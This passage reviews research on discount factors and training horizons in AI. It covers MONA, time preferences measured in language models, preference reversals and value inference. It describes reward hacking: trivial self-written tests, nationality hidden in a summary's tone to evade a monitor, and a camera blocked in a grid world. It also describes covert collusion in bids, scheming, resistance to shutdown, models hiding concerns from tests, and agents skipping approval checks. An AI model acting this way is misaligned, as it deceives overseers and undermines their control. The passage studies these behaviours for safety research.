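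On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, discounting cut Qwen2.5 7B's average response from 218 tokens to 170, while its accuracy stayed at 91.1%. Llama 3 8B's average response fell from 125 tokens to 109, and its accuracy stayed at about 81%. On the harder MATH problems, both models' responses shrank by more than a fifth and accuracy changed by less than 0.3 percentage points. Phi-4, a larger model, gave 37% shorter answers to problems from the AMC 2023 competition, and its accuracy rose from 51% to 61%, but its accuracy on a set of olympiad problems fell by about a percentage point.

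The accuracy matched partly because of how Ayoub and colleagues chose γ. They tried several values and, among those that matched the undiscounted run's accuracy in training, reported the one with the shortest answers. A smaller model's accuracy fell with a lower γ. When they discounted the whole response instead of only the reasoning, models occasionally left out required formatting or dropped zeros from long numbers.

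Discounting did more damage in tasks with many turns. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 models to use tools in AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps. One example task is to move a wake-up alarm earlier and switch off the other alarms. Their method reruns the task's acceptance checks after every turn and rewards the turn for each check that newly passes. It adds a further reward if the whole task succeeds. They compared γ = 1 with γ = 0.95 per turn.

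| Model | Tasks completed, γ = 1 | Tasks completed, γ = 0.95 | Shortest success gets the most credit, γ = 0.95 | The same attempts rescored with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 71.5% | 68.5% | 94.1% of groups | 5.0% |
| 9B | 78.2% | 68.2% | 94.2% of groups | 6.3% |
| 35B | 78.7% | 65.1% | 91.9% of groups | 15.5% |

The last two columns cover groups of attempts at the same task in which every attempt succeeded. Discounting nearly always gave the most credit per turn to the shortest attempt, so the models learned to take fewer turns. Ma and colleagues call this a length tax and prove that inserting a turn that changes nothing lowers the credit of each earlier turn by 1 − γ times the discounted value of the rewards still to come. At γ = 0.95, the tax is 5% per turn, whatever the extra turn was for.

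Discounting lowered success rates most on tasks that need many turns. On hard tasks, the 9B model's success rate fell from 19% without discounting to 10% with it, and its average number of turns fell from 31 to 24. On easy tasks, its success rate fell from 95% to 89%.

Neither experiment tested safety, but discounting's penalty on extra turns suggests one risk. A turn spent asking for approval or checking a backup earns no reward itself, because it does not make any acceptance check pass. At γ = 0.95, taking that turn increases the agent's discounted return only if it raises the expected later reward by more than 5.3%. A check that prevents a 2% chance of failure would not meet that threshold. Discounted training could therefore teach an agent to skip precautions, even though the theoretical argument for a low γ is that it weakens the motive for resisting shutdown.

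The results provide little evidence about that motive. A model that finishes in 24 turns instead of 31 has learned to work faster, but it could still use those 24 turns to draft a thirty-year pension plan or copy itself to another server.

### MONA: short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

A better test keeps the rewards the same and changes only how far back in time they count. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *MONA* (2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.

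Ordinary training reinforces a move for its own reward and for all the rewards that follow. MONA reinforces it only for

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's judgement of how much the move will help later. This is equivalent to γ = 0, or T = 1. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only plans whose separate steps look good to the overseer.

MONA is aimed at reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Farquhar and colleagues call a hack multi-step if at least two of its steps are necessary and neither is enough alone. For example, an agent might disable a sensor in one step and exploit the blind spot in the next. Under MONA, the later gain does not reinforce the first step, so training gives the agent no reason to disable the sensor. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this claim, showing that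 an ordinary agent choosing a move has an incentive to influence all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the present ones. The present reward includes the overseer's approval, so a MONA agent still has an incentive to mislead its overseer.

They tested the method in three settings.

The language model Gemini 1.5 Flash received a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote code to solve it. The tests earned a reward for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. The code earned a reward for passing the model's own tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass, such as tests that all had the same answer. It earned a high measured reward, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code was better. Each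 method had ten training runs, all with the same rewards, so the difference came from whether the reward for the code also reinforced the choice of tests.

**Loan applications.** The same model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, describing an English applicant's finances more sceptically than a Welsh applicant's identical finances. The monitor almost never detected this. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, but the MONA agent's did not. The MONA agent scored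 about as well as possible without using nationality.

In Camera Dropbox, a small grid world, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent should deliver only one. An agent with a long horizon blocks the camera with an object and then delivers both boxes, while the MONA agent delivers one. The hack became more likely as the researchers lengthened the horizon.

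An ordinary discount could also prevent this hack, but the γ needed would depend on the layout. If the honest plan delivers its box in round 5 and the hack delivers boxes in rounds 10 and 15, the honest plan is worth γ^5 and the hack γ^10 + γ^15, ignoring the small per-step penalty. The hack is then worth more when γ exceeds about 0.91. If blocking the camera took less time, this threshold would be lower. A strict cut-off works in any layout where the hack needs more rounds than the horizon allows.

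### What MONA costs and where it fails

An agent trained with MONA can be only as far-sighted as its overseer. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably have scored the move badly, so MONA would have been unlikely to teach it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if the overseer's approval equals the true long-run value of each move. If the approval instead equals the value of each move followed by human expert play, MONA does at least as well as the expert. Ordinary training isn't limited by the overseer's foresight, but it doesn't protect against plans that nobody understands.

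The protection disappears if approval depends on actual outcomes. In one test, the researchers scored each loan summary by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and observing the result. The agent again learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, because the fixed copy responded to that signal. Basing approval on a prediction market could have the same effect. Traders might notice the hidden signal, correctly predict a high reward, and so lead the overseer to approve the hack without understanding it.

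MONA also does not prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises the expected tests and prints the stored answers. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough to judge but large enough to be useful, and a very capable agent could do serious damage in one step. Farquhar and colleagues give no general guarantee even against multi-step hacks, because an agent may complete the first half of one for unrelated reasons and then find the second half immediately rewarding. They also construct a case in which looking one step ahead earns 91 and looking two steps ahead earns −91, so a longer horizon does not always raise the total reward.

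A fourth setting, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion. The agents tried to collude, sometimes by hiding their price limits in the digits of a bid, but never did so consistently, so there was no consistent collusion for MONA to prevent. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA with that year's systems, which they considered too weak to justify its drawbacks.

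*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) followed up on the grid world. It reports results for a neural-network agent from the original team's released data, without repeating the full training. After ordinary training, the agent used the hack in 91.5% of episodes. After MONA, it used the hack in none and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

The new part replaces perfect approval with learned approval. One classifier estimates the chance that a move belongs to intended behaviour, another estimates the chance that it belongs to a hack, and the reward is the first estimate minus the second. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings were run only once. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to hack, so this is very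 weak evidence that MONA stays safe with an imperfect overseer.

### Why short-horizon training may not produce a short-sighted model

MONA shows that the training horizon affects which strategies a model learns from rewards. But a model could plausibly acquire long-range concerns in several other ways.

Selection between models can reward behaviour that training within an episode discourages. Suppose a move, like the earlier button press, earns 1 in this episode but loses 10 in the next. An algorithm that credits each move only with rewards from its own episode counts this one as +1 and reinforces it, so the model ends up averaging −9 per episode. Now suppose the developer trains twenty copies and keeps the one with the best average over many episodes. A copy that happens never to make the move averages 0, so the developer keeps a model that gives up 1 now to avoid losing 10 later, although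 the training algorithm's γ and T have not changed. A company that keeps whichever version of its assistant retains the most users over a month applies the same kind of selection pressure. This can happen only if one episode affects the next, for example through stored memories or users' habits, so it would not arise with unrelated maths problems.

A second source is human text. Language models first learn to predict the next token, with each prediction scored separately against a fixed text. This objective is very short-sighted, yet the resulting models write coherent paragraphs, as Farquhar and colleagues point out. People plan their essays, and a model that imitates those essays has to reproduce the effects of that planning. Human text also describes people who save for retirement, fear death and make sacrifices for their grandchildren. A model could learn these concerns before reinforcement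 learning begins.

Developers also instil long-range concerns on purpose. The philosopher Carlsmith observes in *Scheming AIs* that companies train models to be harmless in short conversations but want the harmlessness to extend much further. For example, a model should refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb will not go off for ten years. If this training works as intended, the model cares about events long after the episode, which critics of discounting should welcome. But Carlsmith also worries that such concerns make a model more likely to scheme, that is, to pretend to share its developers' aims during training so that it can gain power later. A scheming model would do well in short episodes, so its rewards might look the same as those of a model that cared only about the episode.

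### What training does and does not push towards

Defenders of short-horizon training can reply that it at least adds no pressure towards long-range goals. If a model gives up reward in the current episode for something that happens after the episode ends, the algorithm counts only the lost reward and makes the sacrifice less likely. Secret long-term plans also tend to take effort that brings no reward. In the programming and loan settings, ordinary training and MONA started from the same model and used the same rewards, and only ordinary training produced the multi-step hack. In the programming setting, the MONA agents tried parts of the hack during training, but training didn't reinforce these attempts.

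This reply is right about what reinforcement learning adds, but its account of what training removes is weaker. Training can suppress a long-range goal only when the goal lowers the model's reward during training. Suppose a model would give up 2% of its reward to prevent its own replacement, but no training episode ever offers the chance. The goal then never lowers its reward, so no update acts against it. Few training tasks include a working off-switch, so training could easily fail to suppress resistance to shutdown, which is the behaviour that impatience should prevent.

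In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers reversed the sign of the monitor's reward by mistake, so the model got a higher reward for mentioning nationality. It still avoided mentioning it and kept hiding it in the tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the original model already tended not to mention nationality, so it rarely tried the behaviour that would have been rewarded. If a habit from earlier training can survive a reward for breaking it, a concern for long-term outcomes could survive training that leaves those outcomes out of the reward. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that a model with an instilled "character" may pursue hacks that reinforcement learning never rewarded.

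Carlsmith gives another reason to value short horizons, even without certainty about goals. Suppose you want to make a billion dollars legally within a year and cannot see how. An AI that cares only about your approval of its next suggestion could still help you do it, provided you can recognise a good next step. The AI would then be making long-range plans to serve a short-range goal, which gives it less reason to seek power for itself. Carlsmith also lists doubts: people may be unable to judge the steps, developers may lack the control over a model's goals that the scheme assumes, and someone could easily turn such a system into a long-range planner. Companies may also prefer to train on long tasks because they want results over months.

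The training horizon probably influences what a model cares about but doesn't determine it. A long horizon lets training directly reinforce long-range strategies. Shortening the horizon removes that direct reinforcement, but long-term concerns could still develop in other ways.

### The time preferences that models express

If the training algorithm determined how patient models are, models trained with γ = 1 should not discount rewards within an episode, but we could not predict from the algorithm how they would discount over months or years. Researchers have instead measured discounting over calendar time, by asking models to choose between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones.

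*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o fit a hyperbolic discount curve. In the usual form, a reward delayed by D days keeps 1/(1 + kD) of its value, where a higher k means less patience. Unlike γ^t, this curve has a discount rate that falls as the delay grows, and economists often use it to describe people. Among the models tested, the more capable ones fit a hyperbolic curve more closely. Nothing in the standard training objective would produce this shape, so the models more likely learned it from what people write. This is some evidence that human text affects a model's stated time preference more than the γ in the algorithm does.

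Later measurements are less consistent. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found discount rates between a third and an eighth of the human rate (about k = 0.013). At the human rate, $100 in a hundred days is worth about $43 today, and at the models' rates, between $70 and $86. But the models' rates were unstable. Asking for step-by-step reasoning first made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

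Another test checked whether models could apply a stated deadline. Each model chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, and was told to consider results only up to a date between one and five years away. Only the first option paid out before that date. Qwen3-4B chose the second about half the time, and its answer depended mainly on the order of the options. Of 30 models, only leading commercial ones such as Claude, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose correctly in at least 95% of cases. The smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed at longer deadlines.

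In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models showed no regular discounting. Offering a larger premium or a shorter wait did not consistently make them more willing to wait. The tests used sums of roughly $25 to $85. Llama models behaved more regularly than Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B. The conflict with *Utility Engineering* may partly reflect model size, since more capable models gave more orderly answers in that paper and in the deadline test. For the small models, at least, a single discount factor γ would describe their choices poorly.

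Researchers can also change a model's time preference without retraining it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a fixed pattern to Qwen3-4B's internal activity while it was answering, which multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. Reversing the pattern pushed the model towards short-term answers, and stronger settings made its writing worse. The training algorithm's γ and T were the same throughout, so they cannot fully determine the preferences a model expresses in use.

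The answers in all these tests can have explanations other than how much a model cares about the future. Someone who cares about both dates equally might still prefer $50 now to $55 in a year because of interest rates or the risk that the payment never arrives. The models also receive no money, so their answers may only describe what a sensible person would choose. A model could give such answers without ever sacrificing anything of its own for a later result.

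### An experiment that would settle it

Each existing study does part of what is needed to answer this question. Ayoub, Ma and their colleagues varied the discount factor γ but measured length and accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon but looked for reward hacks within an episode. Rios-Sialer and colleagues measured time preference but did not vary the training. A decisive experiment would vary the training horizon and measure what models give up for results beyond that horizon.

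An experiment could train several copies of one model on the same tasks with the same rewards. The return would include rewards from the next 50 turns for some copies and from the next 500 for others. Each trained copy would then face choices unlike its training tasks, where it could give up some success now for a later gain, such as a delayed shutdown or less harm to a user. The gain would come after 10, 40, 60 or 500 turns. The original model would need to face the same choices, to show which concerns it had before this training.

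If the training horizon determines what a model cares about, copies trained on 50 turns should make sacrifices for gains at 40 turns but not at 60, while the other copies should make them at both. If what the model cares about comes from human text or character training, both groups should make these sacrifices about equally often, with no drop at 50 turns. Detecting a fall in the rate of sacrifice from 30% to 20% would take roughly 300 independent choices on each side of the horizon. It would also take several training runs per group, because runs with identical settings can differ a lot. In Ma and colleagues' discounted runs with the 35B model, the completion rate had a standard deviation of more than seven points.

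A positive result would be easier to trust than a negative one. A model that repeatedly gives up reward for gains beyond its training horizon cares about those gains in the behavioural sense, wherever the concern came from. A model that never does so may be short-sighted, or it may have recognised the test and kept the reward to hide its concern for later gains. To tell which, researchers would need to offer choices that the model believes are real, or read its plans from its internal activity. Rios-Sialer and colleagues could read a preference for the short or long term from Qwen3-4B's activity with 99% accuracy, but only for simple written choices. Nobody has shown that this method can find a plan that a model is trying to hide.

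## Whose time preference should the assistant follow?

Even if developers could give an assistant any γ and T, they would still have to choose which values to use. The user also has a time preference, and a benefit under the assistant's discount factor may be a loss under the user's. Nayebi's definition of net benefit, for instance, fixes one γ and one T, so the guarantee covers only the sum they define.

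Suppose an action gives the user a benefit of 1 now and a loss of 0.05 in every later round, like a quick repair that makes software slightly harder to maintain. With no horizon, the discounted losses add up to 0.05·γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 they total 0.45, so the action is worth taking. At γ = 0.99 they total 4.95, so the action is harmful. The benefit and losses are equal at a γ of about 0.952. A short horizon can also make the harmful action look worthwhile. At γ = 0.99, this happens if the assistant counts 23 rounds or fewer, including the current one.

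An assistant with γ = 0.9 could take a hundred such actions at once, prove that each was beneficial under its own γ, and leave a user with γ = 0.99 worse off by 395. Giving the assistant the user's γ would fix this mismatch, but many people don't discount the future at a constant rate, so no single γ describes their preferences.

### How a preference reverses

For a reward t rounds away, people's choices tend to fit the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + kt) better than the exponential weight γ^t. With k = 1, delaying an immediate reward by one round halves its weight, but delaying a reward from ten rounds away to eleven reduces its weight by only 8%. Under exponential discounting, each extra round reduces the weight by the same proportion.

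*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example with k = 1. Buying a gym membership gives a person a reward of −1, exercising in the next round gives −16, and the benefit of having exercised gives 30 in the round after that. Before the purchase, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1 and going home is worth 0, so the person now wants to go home.

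The facts are the same as before, but the relative weights have changed. Exercise is worthwhile if the benefit has more than 53% of the weight of the effort. The benefit has 67% of that weight before the purchase but 50% at the gym, so the preference reverses. For an exponential discounter, the ratio is γ both times, so the preference never reverses. Only exponential discounting guarantees this. Even a cut-off that always lies n rounds ahead can cause reversals.

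Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways a hyperbolic discounter might act. A resolute person buys a gym membership and sticks to the plan to exercise. A naive person buys the membership expecting to use it, but then goes home instead. A sophisticated person foresees this and never buys the membership. Judged from the start, these outcomes are worth 1, −1 and 0 respectively. Even an assistant that knew the person's discount parameter k exactly would not know which outcome to help bring about.

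### The earlier plan or the later wish

Suppose a person asks an assistant to book a gym session and then, on the day of the session, tells it to cancel. The 2024 paper *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes a similar case, in which a user asks an assistant to disregard her earlier requests and help her order fast food. The paper raises the question of whether an assistant should satisfy past, present or future preferences.

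One advantage of the earlier plan is that the person made it when not facing an immediate temptation. Many people want help keeping to such plans, and an assistant that gives way every time cannot provide it. Some tests of language models already favour the longer view. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) scores an assistant as fully aligned if it clearly recommends the better long-term option, and as ambiguous if it only presents both sides. The assistant should recommend that option without lecturing, and the user still makes the choice.

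Overriding an instruction is harder to defend. The person at the gym has to make the effort, and may have learned something since making the plan. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that preferences also change with hunger, stress and age, so a change of mind may not come from impatience. An assistant that treats every change of mind as a lapse would also resist correction, so it would not be corrigible.

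Favouring whatever the person wants later is also risky, because the assistant can influence those wants. An assistant that maximises future satisfaction may gain by making the user easier to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* concludes that common ways of training recommender systems and reward models resemble objectives that reward such influence or reward locking preferences in. Kanwal and Tran would instead have assistants support changes that people endorse on reflection. That rules out crude manipulation, but someone still has to judge which changes a person would endorse.

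A notice period can separate some impatient reversals from real changes of mind. Suppose the person agrees in advance that cancelling a session takes one round's notice. One round ahead, the session is worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2, so the person keeps it. If an injury raises the effort of exercising from 16 to 30, the session is worth −5 and the person cancels. The rule works badly for an injury on the day, so it needs exceptions, and a tempted person may abuse them. But it lets an assistant help with a plan without deciding which of the person's wishes is genuine.

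### When the user has to be patient

The assistant may also have an objective of its own, such as keeping people engaged. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives the user and the algorithm separate discount factors. In the model, the user decides deliberately whether to engage with an item, but impulse determines how long they engage. For example, someone at work may want calm music but listen far longer to a favourite singer, so the service keeps offering that singer.

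The user can correct this by refusing the tempting item. If the singer holds the user's attention for 30 minutes and calm music holds it for 10, calm music becomes the better offer for the service only when the user accepts the singer less than a third of the time. With each refusal, the user gives up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later. Shirali proves that users can steer the algorithm if they look far enough ahead, and that they otherwise end up serving its objective.

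In a simplified version, suppose the singer is worth 1 per round to the user, calm music is worth 1.5, and the service switches for good after five refusals. Refusing is worthwhile only if the user's γ is above 0.92. If the user could send the same signal by clicking a button five times while still listening, with each click subtracting 0.1 from the value, a γ above 0.70 would be enough. Shirali likewise finds that a signal requiring a little effort can greatly reduce the foresight that users need. Without such a signal, short-sighted users are the least able to correct an engagement-driven assistant, even though they most need protection from it.

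### When the shape of the curve matters

In *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) used simulated people to test whether an assistant needs an accurate hyperbolic model of people to help them with distant goals. In their setting, a person might choose a nearer distraction, such as television, over physical therapy. An app can remind the person of the benefits of therapy, which makes them temporarily more patient.

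Moore and colleagues replace the hyperbolic curve with an exponential one with γ = 1/(1 + k). The two curves agree about a delay of one round, but the exponential one falls faster after that, so the app never overestimates the person's willingness to wait. If the app also treats reminders as fully effective, it never fails to send a reminder the person needs. The proof assumes that the person's choices and their results involve no randomness and that the effort along the way carries no penalty.

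The drawback is that the app sends some unnecessary reminders. With k = 1, suppose television is worth 0.3 now and therapy is worth 1 in two rounds. The person values therapy at 1/3 and would choose it without a reminder. In the app's model, γ = 0.5 and therapy is worth only 0.25, so the app sends a reminder anyway. An older approximation, γ = e^(−k), gives an even lower γ and produces more unnecessary reminders.

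The experiments used 1,000 randomly generated environments with 8 to 20 states and dropped the proof's simplifying assumptions. The hyperbolic model did as well as an app with complete information when the app knew how actions led from one state to another, but the fixed exponential model did better when the app had to learn this. The hyperbolic model predicted people's valuations more accurately overall, but its errors more often led the app to withhold a needed reminder.

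So the correct curve helped only when the app already had an accurate model of the environment. The study leaves out preference reversals, and it assumes that the app has the correct value of k, which psychologists can estimate with a questionnaire. It also assumes that therapy is the right goal. A γ that is useful for timing reminders need not be the one the person would want an assistant to plan with.

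### Inferring values under the wrong γ

An assistant can try to infer what people value from what they do, instead of asking them. This is called inverse reinforcement learning, and it requires an assumption about how people turn their values into actions, including their discount factor γ. An assistant that wrongly assumes exponential discounting can misread someone who buys a gym membership and then goes home instead of exercising. Under any exponential discount, that person has paid for nothing, so the assistant must conclude that they made a mistake or enjoy buying memberships.

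Even a small error in γ can matter. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, explain why with an environment of three states, in which a person can go straight to the end or take a detour. The following numbers illustrate their argument:

1. The detour really pays 1 now and nothing later, so its value is 1 whatever the person's γ. The person's γ is 0.99, and going straight to the end is worth 0.
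2. The assistant sees the person take the detour, and assumes γ = 0.9. Payoffs of 1 and then 0 fit the behaviour.
3. Payoffs of 91 and then −100 fit equally well, because 91 − 0.9·100 is also 1.
4. If the assistant settles on 91 and −100 and then evaluates the detour at the person's real γ, the result is 91 − 99 = −8. It concludes that the person should avoid the detour.

A smaller error in γ would have the same effect with larger payoffs, such as 901 and −1,000 if the real γ were 0.91. Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen in any environment where actions make a difference, however close the two discount factors are. They measure the distance between two sets of values on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies alike, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. With a wrong γ, it is impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5, which is about the distance between two unrelated sets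 of values.

This is a worst case that depends on placing no limits on payoffs. If the assistant knew that payoffs in this example could not exceed 10, it would reject both 91 and 901. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible values in this way, though the restriction must not exclude the true ones. The result is a good reason to check inferred values against other evidence, such as what people say they want.

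Knowing the person's discount curve is not enough if the assistant then plans with a different one. In their paper on hyperbolic discounting, Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour under one curve generally does not determine the best plan under another. This problem arises in nearly every environment if the curves differ about a delay of one round. Moore and colleagues' γ = 1/(1 + k) avoids that difference because it matches the hyperbolic curve for the first round. But the curves differ after two rounds, and Skalse and Abate prove that any such difference causes the problem in some environments.

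The assistant cannot avoid these difficulties by relying on its own time preference, because the time preferences that language models express are often unstable. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) tests how shifting a model's time preferences affects its advice to users about taking money now or later.

### Combining different time preferences

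An assistant may serve several people, or one person with several aims, and each person or aim may have a different discount factor γ. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows that adding up their discounted returns can lead to endless procrastination. In the paper's example, work is worth 0.3 per round with γ = 0.9, and play is worth 0.5 per round with γ = 0.5. The same numbers could describe two people who share a household robot.

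| Plan | Combined value |
|---|---|
| Play in every round | 1.00 |
| Work in every round | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. But if the agent recalculates the values each round, it gets the same table and again chooses to play once before working, so it plays forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

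Pitis proves that no fixed reward and discount factor for each situation can, in general, combine the preferences of people with different discount factors. The proof assumes that the combined preferences satisfy the usual conditions for rational choice under uncertainty, stay consistent over time, rank two options equally whenever every individual does, and give every individual some influence. Suppose the first person is indifferent between two options and the second is not. Only the second person's preference affects this comparison, so the combined objective must use the second person's γ. By the same reasoning, it must also use the first person's γ, which is impossible if the two differ.

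The solution is to let the objective depend on history. After each round, the agent multiplies each aim's weight by that aim's own γ. After one round of play, work has a weight of 0.9 and play 0.5. Working from then on is worth 0.9·3 = 2.70, while playing once more first is worth 0.5·0.5 + 0.9·0.9·3 = 2.68, so the agent starts working, as planned. It only has to store one extra number for each aim.

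But the more patient aim comes to dominate. After ten rounds, the weight of work is 357 times the weight of play. If the aims belong to two people, the impatient one still wants things just as much in round 10, but the assistant almost ignores them. It follows everyone's first-round preferences in all later rounds, so the earlier plan again overrides the later wish, now with no provision for a change of mind.

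Pitis proposes a compromise called historical discounting, in which the weights keep moving partway back towards current preferences. The parameter η sets how much of the old weights is kept each round. In one test, the agent gradually came to value occasional play more than constant play. With η = 1, it played once and then worked forever, which was worth 3.200 by its original preferences. With η = 0.9, it played once, worked for 14 rounds and then played every tenth round, which was worth 3.105 by the same measure, only about 3% less. Choosing η is still a moral decision, not a mathematical one, about how much an earlier self may bind a later one.

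### Agents that can modify themselves

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, find that a wrong γ does not cause an agent that can rewrite itself to become worse with each version, but imperfect choice of actions can.

Suppose an agent's control error is at most ε, measured from round 0. Since discounting shrinks late losses as it does late violations, a change to the agent's policy can cost it, from round t onwards, as much as

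ε/γ^t.

This limit grows exponentially until it reaches 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible return. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it is 0.027 in round 100 and 1.5 in round 500, and by round 917 the agent can be as bad as possible. At γ = 0.9 this takes 66 rounds. If an agent cannot modify itself and its control error is at most ε in every round, it never loses more than ε from any round onwards.

Suppose an agent chooses perfectly but uses a γ of 0.9 when the correct γ is 0.99. It can earn 1 per round for seven rounds and nothing afterwards, or nothing for seven rounds and then 1 per round forever. At 0.9, the early income is worth 5.2 and the late income 4.8, so the agent takes the early income. At 0.99, they are worth 6.8 and 93.2, so the agent loses 86 out of a possible 100. Tětek and colleagues' bound on the loss for these two discount factors is about 87.

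This loss is large, but the bound is the same in every round. The agent discounts exponentially, so it judges each possible change to itself by the same γ and has no reason to become worse by that standard. For the same reason, it will not correct itself. A version with γ = 0.99 would choose the late income, which the present version values at 4.8, compared with 5.2 for the alternative. Tětek and colleagues prove that the losses from a slightly wrong utility function or model of the world do not grow either.

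Their analysis assumes that:

- the agent can change its policy in any way, at any time;
- its utility and its beliefs about the world do not depend on the changes themselves;
- utility lies between 0 and 1 in each round, and the agent discounts it exponentially with no horizon;
- the agent's γ is no higher than the correct one;
- nobody corrects the agent.

The bounds describe the worst case, so a real agent might deteriorate much more slowly or not at all. The assumption of exponential discounting also matters, because a hyperbolic discounter that foresaw going home from the gym without exercising would have a reason to rewrite itself before buying the membership, so that it would exercise when the time came.

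Human correction would also change the result. If people restored the original policy every 100 rounds, and its control error was at most 0.01 each time, the loss at γ = 0.99 could not exceed about 0.027. Restoring the policy would not fix a wrong γ, because the original policy has the same γ.
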